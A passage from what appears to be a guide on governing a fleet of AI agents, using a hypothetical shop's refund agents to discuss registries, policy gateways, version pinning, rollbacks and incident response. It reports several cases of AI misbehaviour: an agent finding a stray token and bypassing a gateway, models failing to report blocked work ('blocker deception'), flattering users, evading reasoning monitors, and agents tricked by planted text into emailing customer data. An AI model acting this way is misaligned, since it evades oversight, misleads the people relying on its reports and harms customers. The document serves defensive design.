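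Tools need a review before they enter the registry, because many can do far more than their users need. For example, a department that wants a tool for reading spreadsheets may get one that can also delete them. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security vendor Reco examined 500 public MCP servers and found that half could run operating-system commands directly.

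Suppose an electronics employee asks the support agent to resolve a claim for a lost parcel, and the agent generates a tool call to refund $40 on order 1182.

1. The agent's harness sends the call to the gateway, along with the agent's credential and the task token.
2. The gateway looks up the agent and the refund tool in the registry. Both have entries, and the tool's entry lists this agent.
3. The gateway sends the details to the policy decision point: the agent, the employee, the department, the order, the amount and the time.
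4. The policy decision point answers "ask", because electronics requires approval for refunds above $30.
5. The gateway holds the call and shows an approver the order and the courier's record from the shop's own systems. The approver accepts this one refund.
6. The policy decision point checks the approval and answers "allow". The gateway obtains a short-lived credential and forwards the call to the payment system, which applies its own limits.
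7. The gateway logs the request, the rule that applied, the approver and the result.

An agent without a registry entry would get no further than step 2. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from the registry. A registered agent would still need a decision on each refund.

The gateway has to check the whole call, including its parameters. Refunds of $40 and $4,000 use the same tool, so a gateway that checks only the tool's name cannot distinguish them. AWS offers a gateway that can check individual parameters.

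The agent must also have no route to the payment system except through the gateway. The agent at PocketOS found a token in a file and sent its request straight to Railway, which would have bypassed a gateway. The payment system should therefore reject any agent's request that does not come through the gateway.

### A small policy and a conflict

Suppose the shop's policy on refunds has four parts:

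- **Prohibition.** No agent may send a refund to a card other than the one the customer paid with.
- **General rule.** An agent may refund up to $50 without approval. A larger refund needs an employee's approval.
- **Electronics rule.** On electronics orders, any refund above $30 needs an electronics employee's approval.
- **Exception.** Until the end of 14 December, the electronics rule does not apply to parcels lost in a flood at one courier's depot. The heads of electronics and security granted this on 1 December.

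For a $40 refund on an electronics order, the general rule allows payment and the electronics rule requires approval. Two programmers could read this policy and write software that behaves in opposite ways. The shop therefore needs a fixed order for resolving conflicts:

1. A prohibition always wins, and nobody can grant an exception to it.
2. A current exception switches off only the rule it names.
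3. Of the rules that remain, the strictest applies.
4. If no rule covers the request, the answer is "refuse".

| Request on an electronics order | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $40 on 10 December, parcel not affected by the flood | Ask | The electronics rule is stricter than the general rule |
| $40 on 10 December, parcel lost in the flood | Allow | The exception switches off the electronics rule, and the general rule allows $40 |
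| $60 on 10 December, parcel lost in the flood | Ask | The general rule still requires approval above $50 |
| $40 on 15 December, parcel lost in the flood | Ask | The exception has expired |
| $40 on 10 December, to a different card | Refuse | The prohibition wins |

As with an approval, the software has to check the exception's expiry date at the commit point, not when the task starts.

Some systems resolve conflicts between rules by the order in which the rules appear. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that a company can embed in its own software to run agents. The program first refuses actions that its built-in safety checks rule out, then any write by an agent in read-only mode, and then anything forbidden for the current run. It then checks the company's own rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

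If the shop lists the general rule above the electronics rule, such a system pays the $40 without asking, because it never reaches the electronics rule. Reversing the two fixes this. An exception has to come before all the other rules, which makes careless wording dangerous. If its author writes "allow refunds for parcels lost in the flood" and forgets the $50 limit, the agent can refund any amount for those parcels, because the general rule further down no longer applies.

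When no rule matches a tool call, Agentao allows the call unless the tool's label requires confirmation. A new payment tool could therefore run without approval if somebody forgot to label it. Refusing by default is safer for payments, but a new tool then can't run until someone writes a rule for it.

AWS lets teams write rules in ordinary language. Software then turns them into formal rules for the team to review. The reviewer should test boundary cases, such as a refund of exactly $30, because people use "over $30" loosely, while the formal rule must either include or exclude that amount.

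OpenAI prefers time-limited permissions to permanent ones. It also recommends that when a control blocks a task, operators be able to see which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. An employee who sees only "request denied" will probably try again or find another tool.

### The case for central control

Supporters of central control expect it to enforce rules consistently, provide one inventory and let the organisation repair a fault in one place.

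A common policy is hard to enforce consistently when each team builds its own checks. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm EMA. Only 34.2% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. Ninety-four per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least privilege necessary.

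A central service would apply the same check to every call, but its decisions can only be as consistent as the information it receives. For example, a rule against sending personal data outside the company does not protect a customer list that a department has not labelled as personal data.

With one inventory, the shop can quickly find out who is affected by a fault. If a vendor announces that a tool is unsafe, the platform team looks up which of the 40 agents use it, instead of emailing eight departments and waiting for replies. AWS also argues that managing tools separately for each agent creates "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion". Connecting 40 agents directly to 25 tools could require 40 × 25 = 1,000 pairings, while a gateway needs only 40 + 25 = 65 connections. The gateway mainly reduces engineering work, since someone still has to decide which of the 1,000 pairings to permit.

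Central control saves the most time on repairs. If a bug in a check takes two hours to fix, a shared check needs only one two-hour fix, while 40 separate copies take 80 hours and the last agents stay exposed until someone gets to them.

### Local knowledge and slow approvals

A central team knows less about each department's work than the people who do it. It may not know that electronics has had a run of false claims, or that a typical refund for a damaged sofa is $80. Letting departments tighten the central rules solves the problem for electronics, but home goods employees would still have to approve nearly every sofa refund. Home goods could ask for an exception, but if it needs a new one every month, the shop should change the general rule. Counting current exceptions to each rule would make this easy to notice.

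People may also bypass controls that are too slow. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these managers, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 31% reported use of unapproved tools. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app, and explained that "blocking access doesn't work".

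The survey covers AI in general and records what managers believe, so it does not show that slow approval caused the use of unapproved tools. People may also use those tools because they are cheaper or better. Of the managers who wanted faster authorisation, 91% also wanted approval and monitoring to be more effective.

A central team can easily become a bottleneck. If each of the eight departments submits five requests a week and each request takes an hour to review, the reviews fill one person's 40-hour week. If that person is ill for two weeks, 80 requests pile up. The shop can reduce the load by sorting requests by how much harm the tool could do. A tool that only reads the public product catalogue could get automatic approval, while a payment tool would wait for a full review. The shop could also let departments register agents they already use without being punished, because the platform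 team can protect only the agents it knows about.

These remedies cost money. An organization that will not pay for enough reviewers may be better off letting departments approve low-risk tools themselves, but it should still keep the common registry.

### One shared control or forty separate ones

A defect in a shared control affects every agent that depends on it. Suppose each of the shop's 40 agents has its own control, and each control has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of agents whose control fails is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 a year.

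A shared control might be more reliable because specialists maintain it. Suppose it has a 0.2% chance of failing each year. The expected number of affected agents per year is then 40 × 0.002 = 0.08, a fifth as many as with separate controls, but a single failure affects all 40 agents at once.

| In one year | Forty separate controls | One shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agents affected | 0.4 | 0.08 |
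| Probability that at least one agent is affected | 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% | 0.2% |
| Probability that all 40 are affected | 0.01⁴⁰ = 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.2% |

The calculation makes these assumptions:

- A failure means that the control lets through actions it should have stopped.
- Each control fails at most once a year.
- The separate controls fail independently of each other.
- The two failure rates are guesses chosen for illustration, not measurements.

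Whether the shared control is better also depends on how much a joint failure would lose. If one agent's failure causes a loss of L, separate controls have an expected annual loss of 0.4L. The shared control's expected annual loss is 0.002 times the loss from a joint failure, so the two are equal when a joint failure causes a loss of 200L, five times the loss from 40 separate failures. A joint failure could do more damage than 40 separate ones because staff would have to investigate every agent at once, with no trustworthy agents left to take over the work.

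The option with the lower expected cost can also carry a risk of ruin. This example sets L at $25,000, the most the refund agent can pay out in a day, and assumes for simplicity that all 40 agents could lose that much. Expected losses are $10,000 a year with separate controls and $2,000 with the shared control, but a joint failure costs $1 million at once. A shop with $500,000 in the bank might reasonably pay more each year to avoid that possibility.

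The probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ assumes that the controls fail independently, which real controls seldom do. If the eight departments copied their checks from the same template, one bug in the template could disable all 40. The separate copies would then have the same weakness as a shared control and take longer to repair. However, a shared control may attract more attackers, because breaking it exposes every agent. If that raised its failure rate from 0.2% to 1%, it would no longer reduce the expected number of affected agents.

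In August 2026, several vendors patched flaws in shared infrastructure that runs agents, including the one AWS describes in *CVE-2026-18830* (2026).

The shop can keep the shared control and add a second one that works differently, such as the payment system's own cap on refunds, provided the cap does not use the gateway's code or rules. If the cap has a 1% probability of failing and the two controls fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same year is 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends central policy decision points but also advises against relying on a single security mechanism.

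A control can also fail by refusing everything. If the policy decision point goes down and the gateway refuses all calls, 40 agents stop. During an outage, the shop could still let agents look up public product information, since this needs no decision about a person or a payment, but refunds should wait until the policy decision point is working again.

### Who is responsible on a provider's platform

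The shop may run the platform itself or pay a provider to run it. According to OpenAI, a company that runs its own agents controls the runtime, the credentials and the access rules, while the model provider runs the model service and processes the data it receives. OpenAI says a provider that operates the whole platform also takes on much of the responsibility for infrastructure, service security and tenant isolation.

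The provider has to protect stored credentials and enforce their limits, and the company has to choose those limits and check that they work. If a shop gives the platform a credential for refunds of up to $5,000 when it meant $50, a tricked agent can pay out $5,000 without any failure by the provider. If the shop sets the limit correctly and the platform doesn't enforce it, the provider is at fault. Customers will blame the shop in both cases, and the contract decides who pays for the loss.

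In many arrangements, the provider runs some parts and the customer runs others. For example, a provider's agent may reach the shop's database through a connector that the shop runs on its own server. OpenAI points out that the customer remains responsible for the connector even when a remote agent starts the request.

The shop can set its own limits, but it cannot check provider controls that it cannot see. Google's customers had this problem in the Dialogflow CX case. OpenAI advises companies to find out what evidence a provider can supply. They should do this before signing a contract, while they can still choose another provider.

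Salesforce runs the controls for its customers. According to Krishnaprasad, in *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*, all data access goes through one enforcement layer, which checks each request before returning any data. The rules can depend on the person's role and can cover single fields or rows, and the layer can mask sensitive values. When an agent acts for a user, each request includes the user's identity. The same rules apply to people, ordinary programs and agents, so an agent cannot get more data by rephrasing its request.

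This is a good design for controlling what an agent can read, but it would not by itself stop the agent from misusing data it is allowed to read, as in the PipeLeak attack, where the agent retrieved lead records and emailed them to the attacker. Salesforce's MuleSoft product also checks traffic with other companies' systems, but Krishnaprasad writes that it does so "where those policies are configured and enforced". A connection that nobody has configured may go unchecked.

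When a company uses Agentao, the model proposes a tool call, and the company's own software allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The same check covers built-in tools, outside MCP servers and tasks handed to other agents. The company can add code that refuses a call or changes an "allow" to an "ask", and it receives a record of each decision.

The company therefore has more control over the rules and can inspect the program that applies them, but it also has to maintain that program and secure the computer it runs on. Jin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety, and their design assumes that the company's application and operating system are trustworthy. A small company without security engineers would probably make more mistakes running Agentao than configuring Salesforce.

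A company can also use both. If the shop keeps customer cases in Salesforce and handles refunds in its own payment system, Salesforce's layer can limit what the agent reads, and the shop's gateway can limit what the agent pays. The shop then has to make sure a customer's case carries the same department label in both systems.

### How many agents are missing from the registry

Most figures on unregistered agents come from companies that sell security or identity products. The most prominent figure is from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The Alliance had also asked about registries a few months earlier.

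| Source | Finding | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security, which helped to write the questions |
| EMA, in Mascellino | 47% had no reliable inventory of agents | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security |
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and October 2025 | 21% kept a real-time registry and 8% had none | 285 IT and security professionals | Strata, which helped to write the questions |
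| Reco, in Muncaster | 80% of AI tools ran without IT oversight | Usage data from an unstated number of large enterprises | Reco |

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that 82% of enterprises in the January survey had found at least one agent or workflow that security or IT had not known about. The press release says these enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent that the company has found is no longer unknown. Companies that search carefully will find more. The survey result also counts a company that found one such agent among 500 the same as one that found 200.

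The alliance says the 82% contradicts the 68% of organisations that reported high visibility. Both figures could be accurate, since a company may be confident because its searches find unknown agents. But 41% of respondents had discovered unknown agents several times, which suggests that new ones keep appearing.

EMA's 47% depends on treating inventories kept by hand as unreliable. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53% of respondents had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand, and 28.2% had only partial visibility. EMA's treatment is fair for a company with thousands of agents, but a company with 40 could manage with a spreadsheet if somebody kept it up to date.

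According to GDN Online, 14% of EMA's respondents let agents connect to outside tools through MCP without restriction. Most of the others had an approved list, but only 49% of those with a list had a team that regularly maintained and audited it.

Government audits are better evidence in one respect, because the auditors examine records and have no product to sell. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), from the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General, found that 73 of the department's 82 AI uses in operation had started without the required security authorisation and were missing from its security register. They appeared in a separate inventory of AI uses, so the department knew about them. But that inventory relied on staff to report their own projects once a year, and the inspectors could not verify that it was complete.

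The audit office of the US Congress, GAO (2026), found a similar problem at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. The agency's AI inventory left out several tools for building criminal cases. Several bodies oversaw individual uses of AI, but GAO found that none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. Both audits cover all kinds of AI, so they cannot show how many agents were unregistered.

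Together, these sources support the conclusion that incomplete inventories are common, but none of them gives a reliable estimate of the share of agents that are unregistered, because undiscovered agents can't be counted.

The shop can look for unregistered agents without a survey. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. Credentials in use, bills from model providers and network traffic to their services can reveal an agent that isn't in the registry. If the shop finds one, it should identify the owner before shutting the agent down, since a department may depend on it.

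The comparison should also identify agents that nobody uses any more. In EMA's survey, companies had indefinitely paused or ended 30% of their pilot projects with agents, often without removing the credentials. In the alliance's January survey, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The shop could make every credential depend on a registry entry that the owner has to renew each quarter. An abandoned agent would then lose its access automatically within three months.

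## Managing versions of models, prompts, tools and policies

The registry lists the shop's refund agent and its owner, but not what the agent was running when it paid a particular refund. To know that, the shop needs to record the agent's release, which is the combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions and policy it runs at a given time.

The code's version number isn't enough to identify how an agent behaves. Suppose the refund agent's code stays at version 3.1 all week. On Tuesday someone in support changes its standing instructions (the system prompt) from "refund parcels the courier has marked as lost" to "refund parcels that have not arrived". On Wednesday the agent starts refunding parcels that are merely late, and an engineer who compares that day's code with Monday's won't find the cause because the code is the same.

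### What can change, and who changes it

| Part | Who usually changes it | How the departments find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider | From an announcement if the model has a new name, perhaps not at all if the provider updates it under the old one |
| System prompt | The agent's owner, or the platform team for any shared part | Only if the person who edits it tells them |
| Tool description and arguments | Whoever runs the tool server, often another company | Often not at all, because the harness just loads the new list |
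| Permissions | Security staff | When a call fails, or not at all if the permissions have grown |
| Policy | The owner of the rule | From the platform team, though an exception can expire without anyone doing anything |
| Retrieved data | Anyone who edits a document or sends in a ticket | They don't |
| Memory | The agent | They don't |

Retrieved data and memory change with almost every ticket, so counting them as part of the release makes little sense. But they can alter an agent's behaviour as much as a new prompt can, so for each refund, the shop's log should record the release and which passages and saved notes the model received.

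Even with a complete record, the shop can't replay a mistake exactly. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently when given identical prompts, partly because models have some randomness built in. The record mainly helps the shop narrow down the cause.

### An agent bill of materials

OpenAI recommends keeping an agent bill of materials, a list of the software behind an agent with evidence of where each part came from and whether anyone has altered it. For the refund agent, the list might contain:

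- The model, `gpt-6-astra`
- The harness, version 3.1
- A fingerprint of the standing instructions
- Each tool's version, with a fingerprint of its name, description and arguments
- The permissions, including the $50 refund limit
- The policy, version 22

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing a single comma changes the code. The platform can compute another fingerprint from the whole list and use it as the release number. Then nobody can change a part and accidentally keep the old number, as happened with the code version above.

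The shop can fingerprint its own prompt, but it can't fingerprint a model that runs on a provider's servers, so it has to trust that the provider hasn't changed the model while keeping the same name.

### When an update adds a write action

A read-only connector may gain a write action in its next update. OpenAI advises blocking any such action until the appropriate owner has reviewed it. How easily the shop can block the action depends on how the update adds it. Suppose the shop has approved a courier's MCP server with one tool, `get_parcel`, which takes a tracking number and returns the parcel's status.

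| Overnight change at the courier | What the shop can see | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A second tool, `redirect_parcel` | A new name in the tool list | A gateway that refuses tools without a registry entry |
| An optional argument, `new_address`, in `get_parcel` | The same name with different arguments | A comparison with the recorded fingerprint |
| An email to the customer at every lookup | Nothing | A test that looks for side effects, or a notice from the courier |

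The optional argument is the most dangerous of these. A registry that records only tool names would let it through, and a tricked agent could then send a customer's parcel to a thief while the log shows an ordinary call to `get_parcel`. Logging the arguments would help an investigator afterwards but would not prevent the theft.

A read-only credential might stop the first two changes even if nobody at the shop noticed them, but this depends on how the courier defines its scopes. If the shop's credential covers "parcels" in general, it may also cover a new way to redirect parcels as soon as the courier adds one.

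Changes to a tool's description need a review too, even when its code stays the same. If the courier rewrote the description of `get_parcel` to say that agents should call it before answering any question about an order, the shop's agents would probably call it far more often. The reviewer should see the old and new text side by side. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language, and a list of approved tools and their versions.

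A new tool that looks harmless can also be dangerous in combination with one the agent already has, as reading and emailing were in ShareLeak. If the shop has 25 tools, adding one creates 25 new pairs. Most need no attention, so the reviewer can start with the tools that return customer data.

### Pinning, and what it cannot hold still

Pinning means keeping a part at an exact version until someone deliberately changes it. Developers usually pin a model by calling it by its full name. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI offers its November models to developers as `gpt-6.2-astra` and `gpt-6.2-sol`. An agent that calls `gpt-6-astra` therefore stays on the earlier model until somebody edits the name.

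Pinning code by name is unreliable because a branch can have the same name as a fixed version, as in the Claude Code plugin flaw described earlier. Pinning to a fingerprint avoids this problem because different code has a different fingerprint.

The third change at the courier is harder to guard against. Even if the shop pinned the definition of `get_parcel`, the courier would still decide what its servers do when a call arrives.

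OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows what can happen when users have no pinned model version. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and the update had reached its general users by 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

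OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began returning users to the earlier model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was quicker because it didn't require replacing the model. Neither step reversed decisions people had already made on the flattering model's advice.

### One upgrade, better and worse

OpenAI withdrew its mistaken GPT-4o update, but an upgrade that a provider keeps can also make some behaviour worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this on a page titled "Blocker Deception".

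For the refund agent, the second change could matter more than the first. Suppose the courier's server is down and the agent cannot check a parcel. If the agent reports this, the employee can wait for the server to come back. If it writes only that it has reviewed the case and recommends a refund, the employee has no reason to look further. The payment limits already restrict improper refunds, but they don't prevent the agent from leaving a failed check out of its report.

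OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The shop's harness doesn't include those instructions, so the shop would have to write and test its own. This is another reason to record the model and prompt together, since how well a model reports obstacles may depend on its prompt.

The models also became less resistant to jailbreaks, according to the system card findings summarized in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A company that relies on such a monitor would want to retest the monitor before upgrading.

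The previous upgrade also had mixed results. On a benchmark of difficult business tasks in which a model might expose confidential information or delete data, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But it reported that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it doesn't show that the model does this in ordinary work.

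These results come from a provider's tests of its own models. A provider has more reason to publicise improvements than setbacks, so the reported setbacks are fairly credible. It is less clear how far either kind of result applies to a shop that handles lost parcels, and user reactions don't settle this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative because the model, though it solves very hard problems, often misjudges what the user wanted. That is one writer's reading of the comments, and people who are content with a model may not post about it.

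### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether a new release still handles cases that the old one handled correctly. The most useful cases come from real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra produced about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The shop can do the same on a smaller scale by running both releases on 1,000 past tickets, with a copy of the payment system that pays nobody. Suppose the old release gets 985 right and the new one 988. The new release looks slightly better, but the totals hide which tickets changed:

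| | New release right | New release wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old release right | 978 | 7 |
| Old release wrong | 10 | 5 |

The new release fixed ten cases and broke seven. If it were no better or worse than the old one, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 would occur about 63% of the time, so the test gives no real evidence of an overall improvement. The seven broken cases are more useful to examine than the totals. If all seven involve a missing tracking record, the shop has probably found a specific fault that it can fix before the switch.

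Past tickets contain only the attacks that people have already tried, and the 300-trial calculation in an earlier section applies here too. The shop should add a few cases after every incident, including some in which a tool fails, since OpenAI might have caught the GPT-4o problem with a test for flattery.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a new release goes to a few agents or a small share of the work first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. How well this works depends on which agents get it first.

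Suppose the platform team updates a delivery-status tool that all 40 agents share, to make it simpler. The old version returned "in transit", "delivered" or "lost", and the new one returns only "delivered" or "not delivered". Thirty-five agents handle the change correctly, but five treat "not delivered" as "lost".

If the team tries the update on four agents picked at random, the probability that at least one of the five is among them is

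1 − (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 43%

It rises to 78% with ten agents. The team would do better to choose agents by how they use the tool's answer, and include at least one that pays refunds, one that emails customers and one that orders goods. The team can use the bill of materials to choose them, because it lists what each agent can do with the answer.

The trial also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. That may happen within hours if the agent handles 20 parcels a day, but an agent that prepares a monthly report could look fine for weeks.

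### Returning 40 agents to the earlier release

Suppose the team picks its four agents at random, sees no trouble, and updates all 40 at nine on a Monday morning. By one o'clock, two support agents have issued 60 wrong refunds of $40 each, $2,400 in total. A third agent has emailed 200 customers that their parcels are lost. A fourth has ordered 30 replacements, and a fifth has saved 12 notes to its memory, including one saying that a particular depot loses most of its parcels.

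The shop normally issues about 17 refunds an hour, and the wrong refunds add 15. The total of about 32 does not trigger the shop's alert, which is set for more than 40 an hour. The shop finds out because customers write in to say they have both the parcel and the money.

The engineer on call returns all 40 agents to the earlier release, which is what rollback means for software. This takes a few minutes.

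| | After the rollback |
|---|---|
| The tool's code and description | Restored |
| New tasks | They get "in transit" and "lost" again |
| Tasks already under way | They may still have the wrong status in the context window, so the engineer has to restart them |
| 60 refunds | Still paid, and the shop has to decide which to charge back |
| 200 emails | Still in the customers' inboxes |
| 30 replacement orders | Still active, and some parcels may have left the warehouse |
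| 12 notes in memory | Still there, and they load in the next session |

The notes are easy to overlook. On Monday afternoon the fifth agent runs the old release with a memory written by the faulty one, and nobody has tested that combination. If the note about the depot remains, the agent may keep treating late parcels from there as lost, which will make it look as though the rollback failed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rollback as a way to return to "known-good agent behaviours", but restoring the software alone is not enough when an agent has a lasting memory.

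Cleaning up is much easier if the platform attaches the release number to every refund, email, order and saved note. The accounts manager can then list everything the five agents did under the faulty release, instead of checking each refund since nine o'clock by hand. The manager still has to separate the wrong refunds from the correct ones, and then follow the compensation steps described earlier.

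A rollback can also restore things that the shop meant to remove. If the shop has lowered its refund limit from $100 to $50 since the earlier release, restoring that release in full would bring back the $100 limit. Withdrawn permissions should therefore stay withdrawn, whichever release the agents run. If the tool update also fixed a security flaw, the rollback would bring the flaw back for all 40 agents. The team could return only the five affected agents to the old version, but it would then have to maintain two versions until it repaired the new one.

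### Pin or update?

A shop that pins a model version keeps a release it has tested, along with all its known flaws. A shop that stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the improvement on OpenAI's business benchmark. Attackers also have longer to study an old release, and once a vendor publishes a fix, it may show them where the flaw was. An older model can also cost more. By Willison's figures, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 25% more than GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40.

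If the shop updates promptly, it gets the fixes sooner, but also behaviour that nobody there has seen. Suppose a new release would cut wrong refunds from four a day to two, saving up to $100 a day, but may have a serious fault that pays out the full daily limit of $25,000 before someone stops it. The shop could test the release for 30 days before switching, switch at once, or let the release handle one refund in ten for a week under its own cap of $2,500 a day.

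| | Savings missed | Expected total cost if a fault has a 5% chance | If it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for 30 days | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Switch at once | $0 | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| One refund in ten for a week | $630 | $755 | $1,130 |

The figures are invented and based on the assumption that either kind of trial would reveal the fault, with at most one day's loss. The limited trial costs least in both cases, mainly because of its separate cap. Whether a long test is better than an immediate switch depends on how likely a serious fault is, which the shop can only guess. A fault that appears only under attack could go undetected with any of these options.

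The parts of a release need not all go out on the same schedule. A fix for a flaw that attackers already use should go out within hours, even if it breaks something, because the shop can switch off the affected tool in the meantime. A new model can usually wait for a week's trial. Tool definitions from outside companies should stay pinned until somebody has read the changes.

Providers retire old models, so a pin on a hosted model is always temporary. When a provider announces a retirement date, the shop can use the bill of materials to find which of its 40 agents use that model, and the regression tests to find which of them would behave differently on the replacement. After that date, earlier releases that depended on the retired model no longer work, so the engineer can't roll back to them if the replacement causes problems. The best fallback may then be to let the agent only propose refunds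 until the shop has fixed the problem.

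## Incident response across the organisation

The faulty delivery-status tool caused 60 wrong refunds. Returning the agents to the earlier release took minutes, but several departments had to do the rest of the work. Support had to write to 200 customers, purchasing to cancel 30 replacement orders, accounts to recover the money, and the platform team to work out which of the 40 agents had misread the tool's output.

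### What counts as an agent incident

OpenAI counts a failure or misuse as an agent incident if it causes or could plausibly cause an unauthorised effect. The definition includes attempts that a control blocked, but excludes harm that follows from an organisation's deliberate decision.

| Event | Example at the shop | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | Planted text leads an agent to email the customer list to a stranger, and the gateway refuses the call | Find the text, and check whether any other agent lacks the same block |
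| Completed unauthorised effect | The agent pays a refund because a ticket falsely claims a manager's approval | Stop the agent, cancel its credentials and recover the money |
| Authorised but harmful effect | The shop tells the agent to refund every parcel that is five days late, and a snowstorm delays 300 of them | Change the rule |

Cancelling the agent's credentials would not fix the snowstorm problem, because employees applying the same rule by hand would have paid the same refunds. Responders often can't tell at first whether a wrong refund was authorised. A refund under the standing rule is authorised if the courier's record wrongly lists the parcel as lost, but not if the agent made up the record. Until someone has checked the record, the shop should treat a cluster of wrong refunds as an incident.

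Not every blocked call needs an investigation. A payment system with a limit of 500 refunds a day refuses the next one whether the shop is under attack or just busy. But an attempt to send customer data to an unknown address does need investigation, because another agent may read the same planted text that prompted it and have no block. OpenAI bases severity on what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments may be exposed, so a blocked attempt can rank above a completed $40 refund.

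### Why one department cannot respond alone

When the refund agent was a single workflow, the head of support could switch it off and see most of the damage in support's own records. On the shared platform, support hears from the customers, accounts sees the money leave, and the platform team sees the tool's errors. Each team may mistake its part of the incident for a minor problem. The head of support also has no authority to stop marketing's agent, even if it uses the same faulty tool.

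The shop therefore needs an incident lead who can act across departments during an incident, and one place where anyone can report a problem. The engineer on call, who is already allowed to stop any agent, can be the lead for the first hour. Department heads have to agree beforehand that whoever takes over has the same power, because it won't be practical to get eight approvals at night or on a weekend.

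### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Responders stop the active work, remove the narrowest capability causing the risk, repair what the agent changed, and use the incident to improve the organisation's policy or tests.

Stopping an agent ends its run, while revoking its access cancels the credentials and approvals that let it act. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because ending a run may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a credential does not end work already under way.

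Suppose a planning agent misreads a batch of tickets and, within five minutes, sends 80 wrong refunds of $40 each to an execution agent. The execution agent pays one every two minutes, which is too slow to trigger the shop's alert. Its access token expires at minute 60. An employee spots the mistake, and at minute 5 an engineer stops the planning agent but does nothing else.

| Minute | What happens | Wrong refunds paid so far |
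|---|---|---|
| 0 | The planning agent starts handing over wrong refunds | 0 |
| 5 | The engineer stops the planning agent, with 78 refunds still in the queue | 2 |
| 59 | The execution agent is still paying, with the same token | 29 |
| 60 | The token expires, and the server issues a new one because nobody has cancelled the task | 30 |
| 160 | The queue is empty | 80 |

The shop loses $3,200, nearly all of it after the engineer stopped the agent that made the mistake. Further steps at minute 5 would have changed the result:

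| What the engineer does at minute 5 | Wrong refunds paid afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stops the planning agent | 78 ($3,120) |
| Also blocks new tokens | 27 ($1,080) |
| Also cancels the current token | 0, but the 78 tasks will run if someone restores access |
| Also holds the queue | 0, and an employee can sort the tasks before refunds resume |

Cancelling the token may not take effect immediately. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. If the payment system works this way, it will accept the token until minute 60 even after the server has cancelled it, so the engineer has to block the execution agent in the payment system itself.

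If responders revoke an agent's permission to pay refunds but don't stop the agent, it may still read customer cases and send emails, or look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. Stopping the agent can also cause problems, for instance if it has already emailed a customer to promise a refund. Responders should save the queue and the agents' context windows before they clear anything, because both help explain the mistake and find customers whose promised refunds are now on hold.

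### Finding other agents exposed to the same cause

Once the refunds have stopped, the incident lead has to find out whether other agents have the same fault. The suspected cause determines where to look and how little can be shut down to contain the fault.

| Suspected cause | Where to find other exposed agents | Smallest useful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool version | Bills of materials | That tool, for every agent |
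| New model or prompt | Bills of materials | Write access for agents on that release |
| Stolen or overly broad credential | Records of the server that issued it and the systems that accepted it | That credential |
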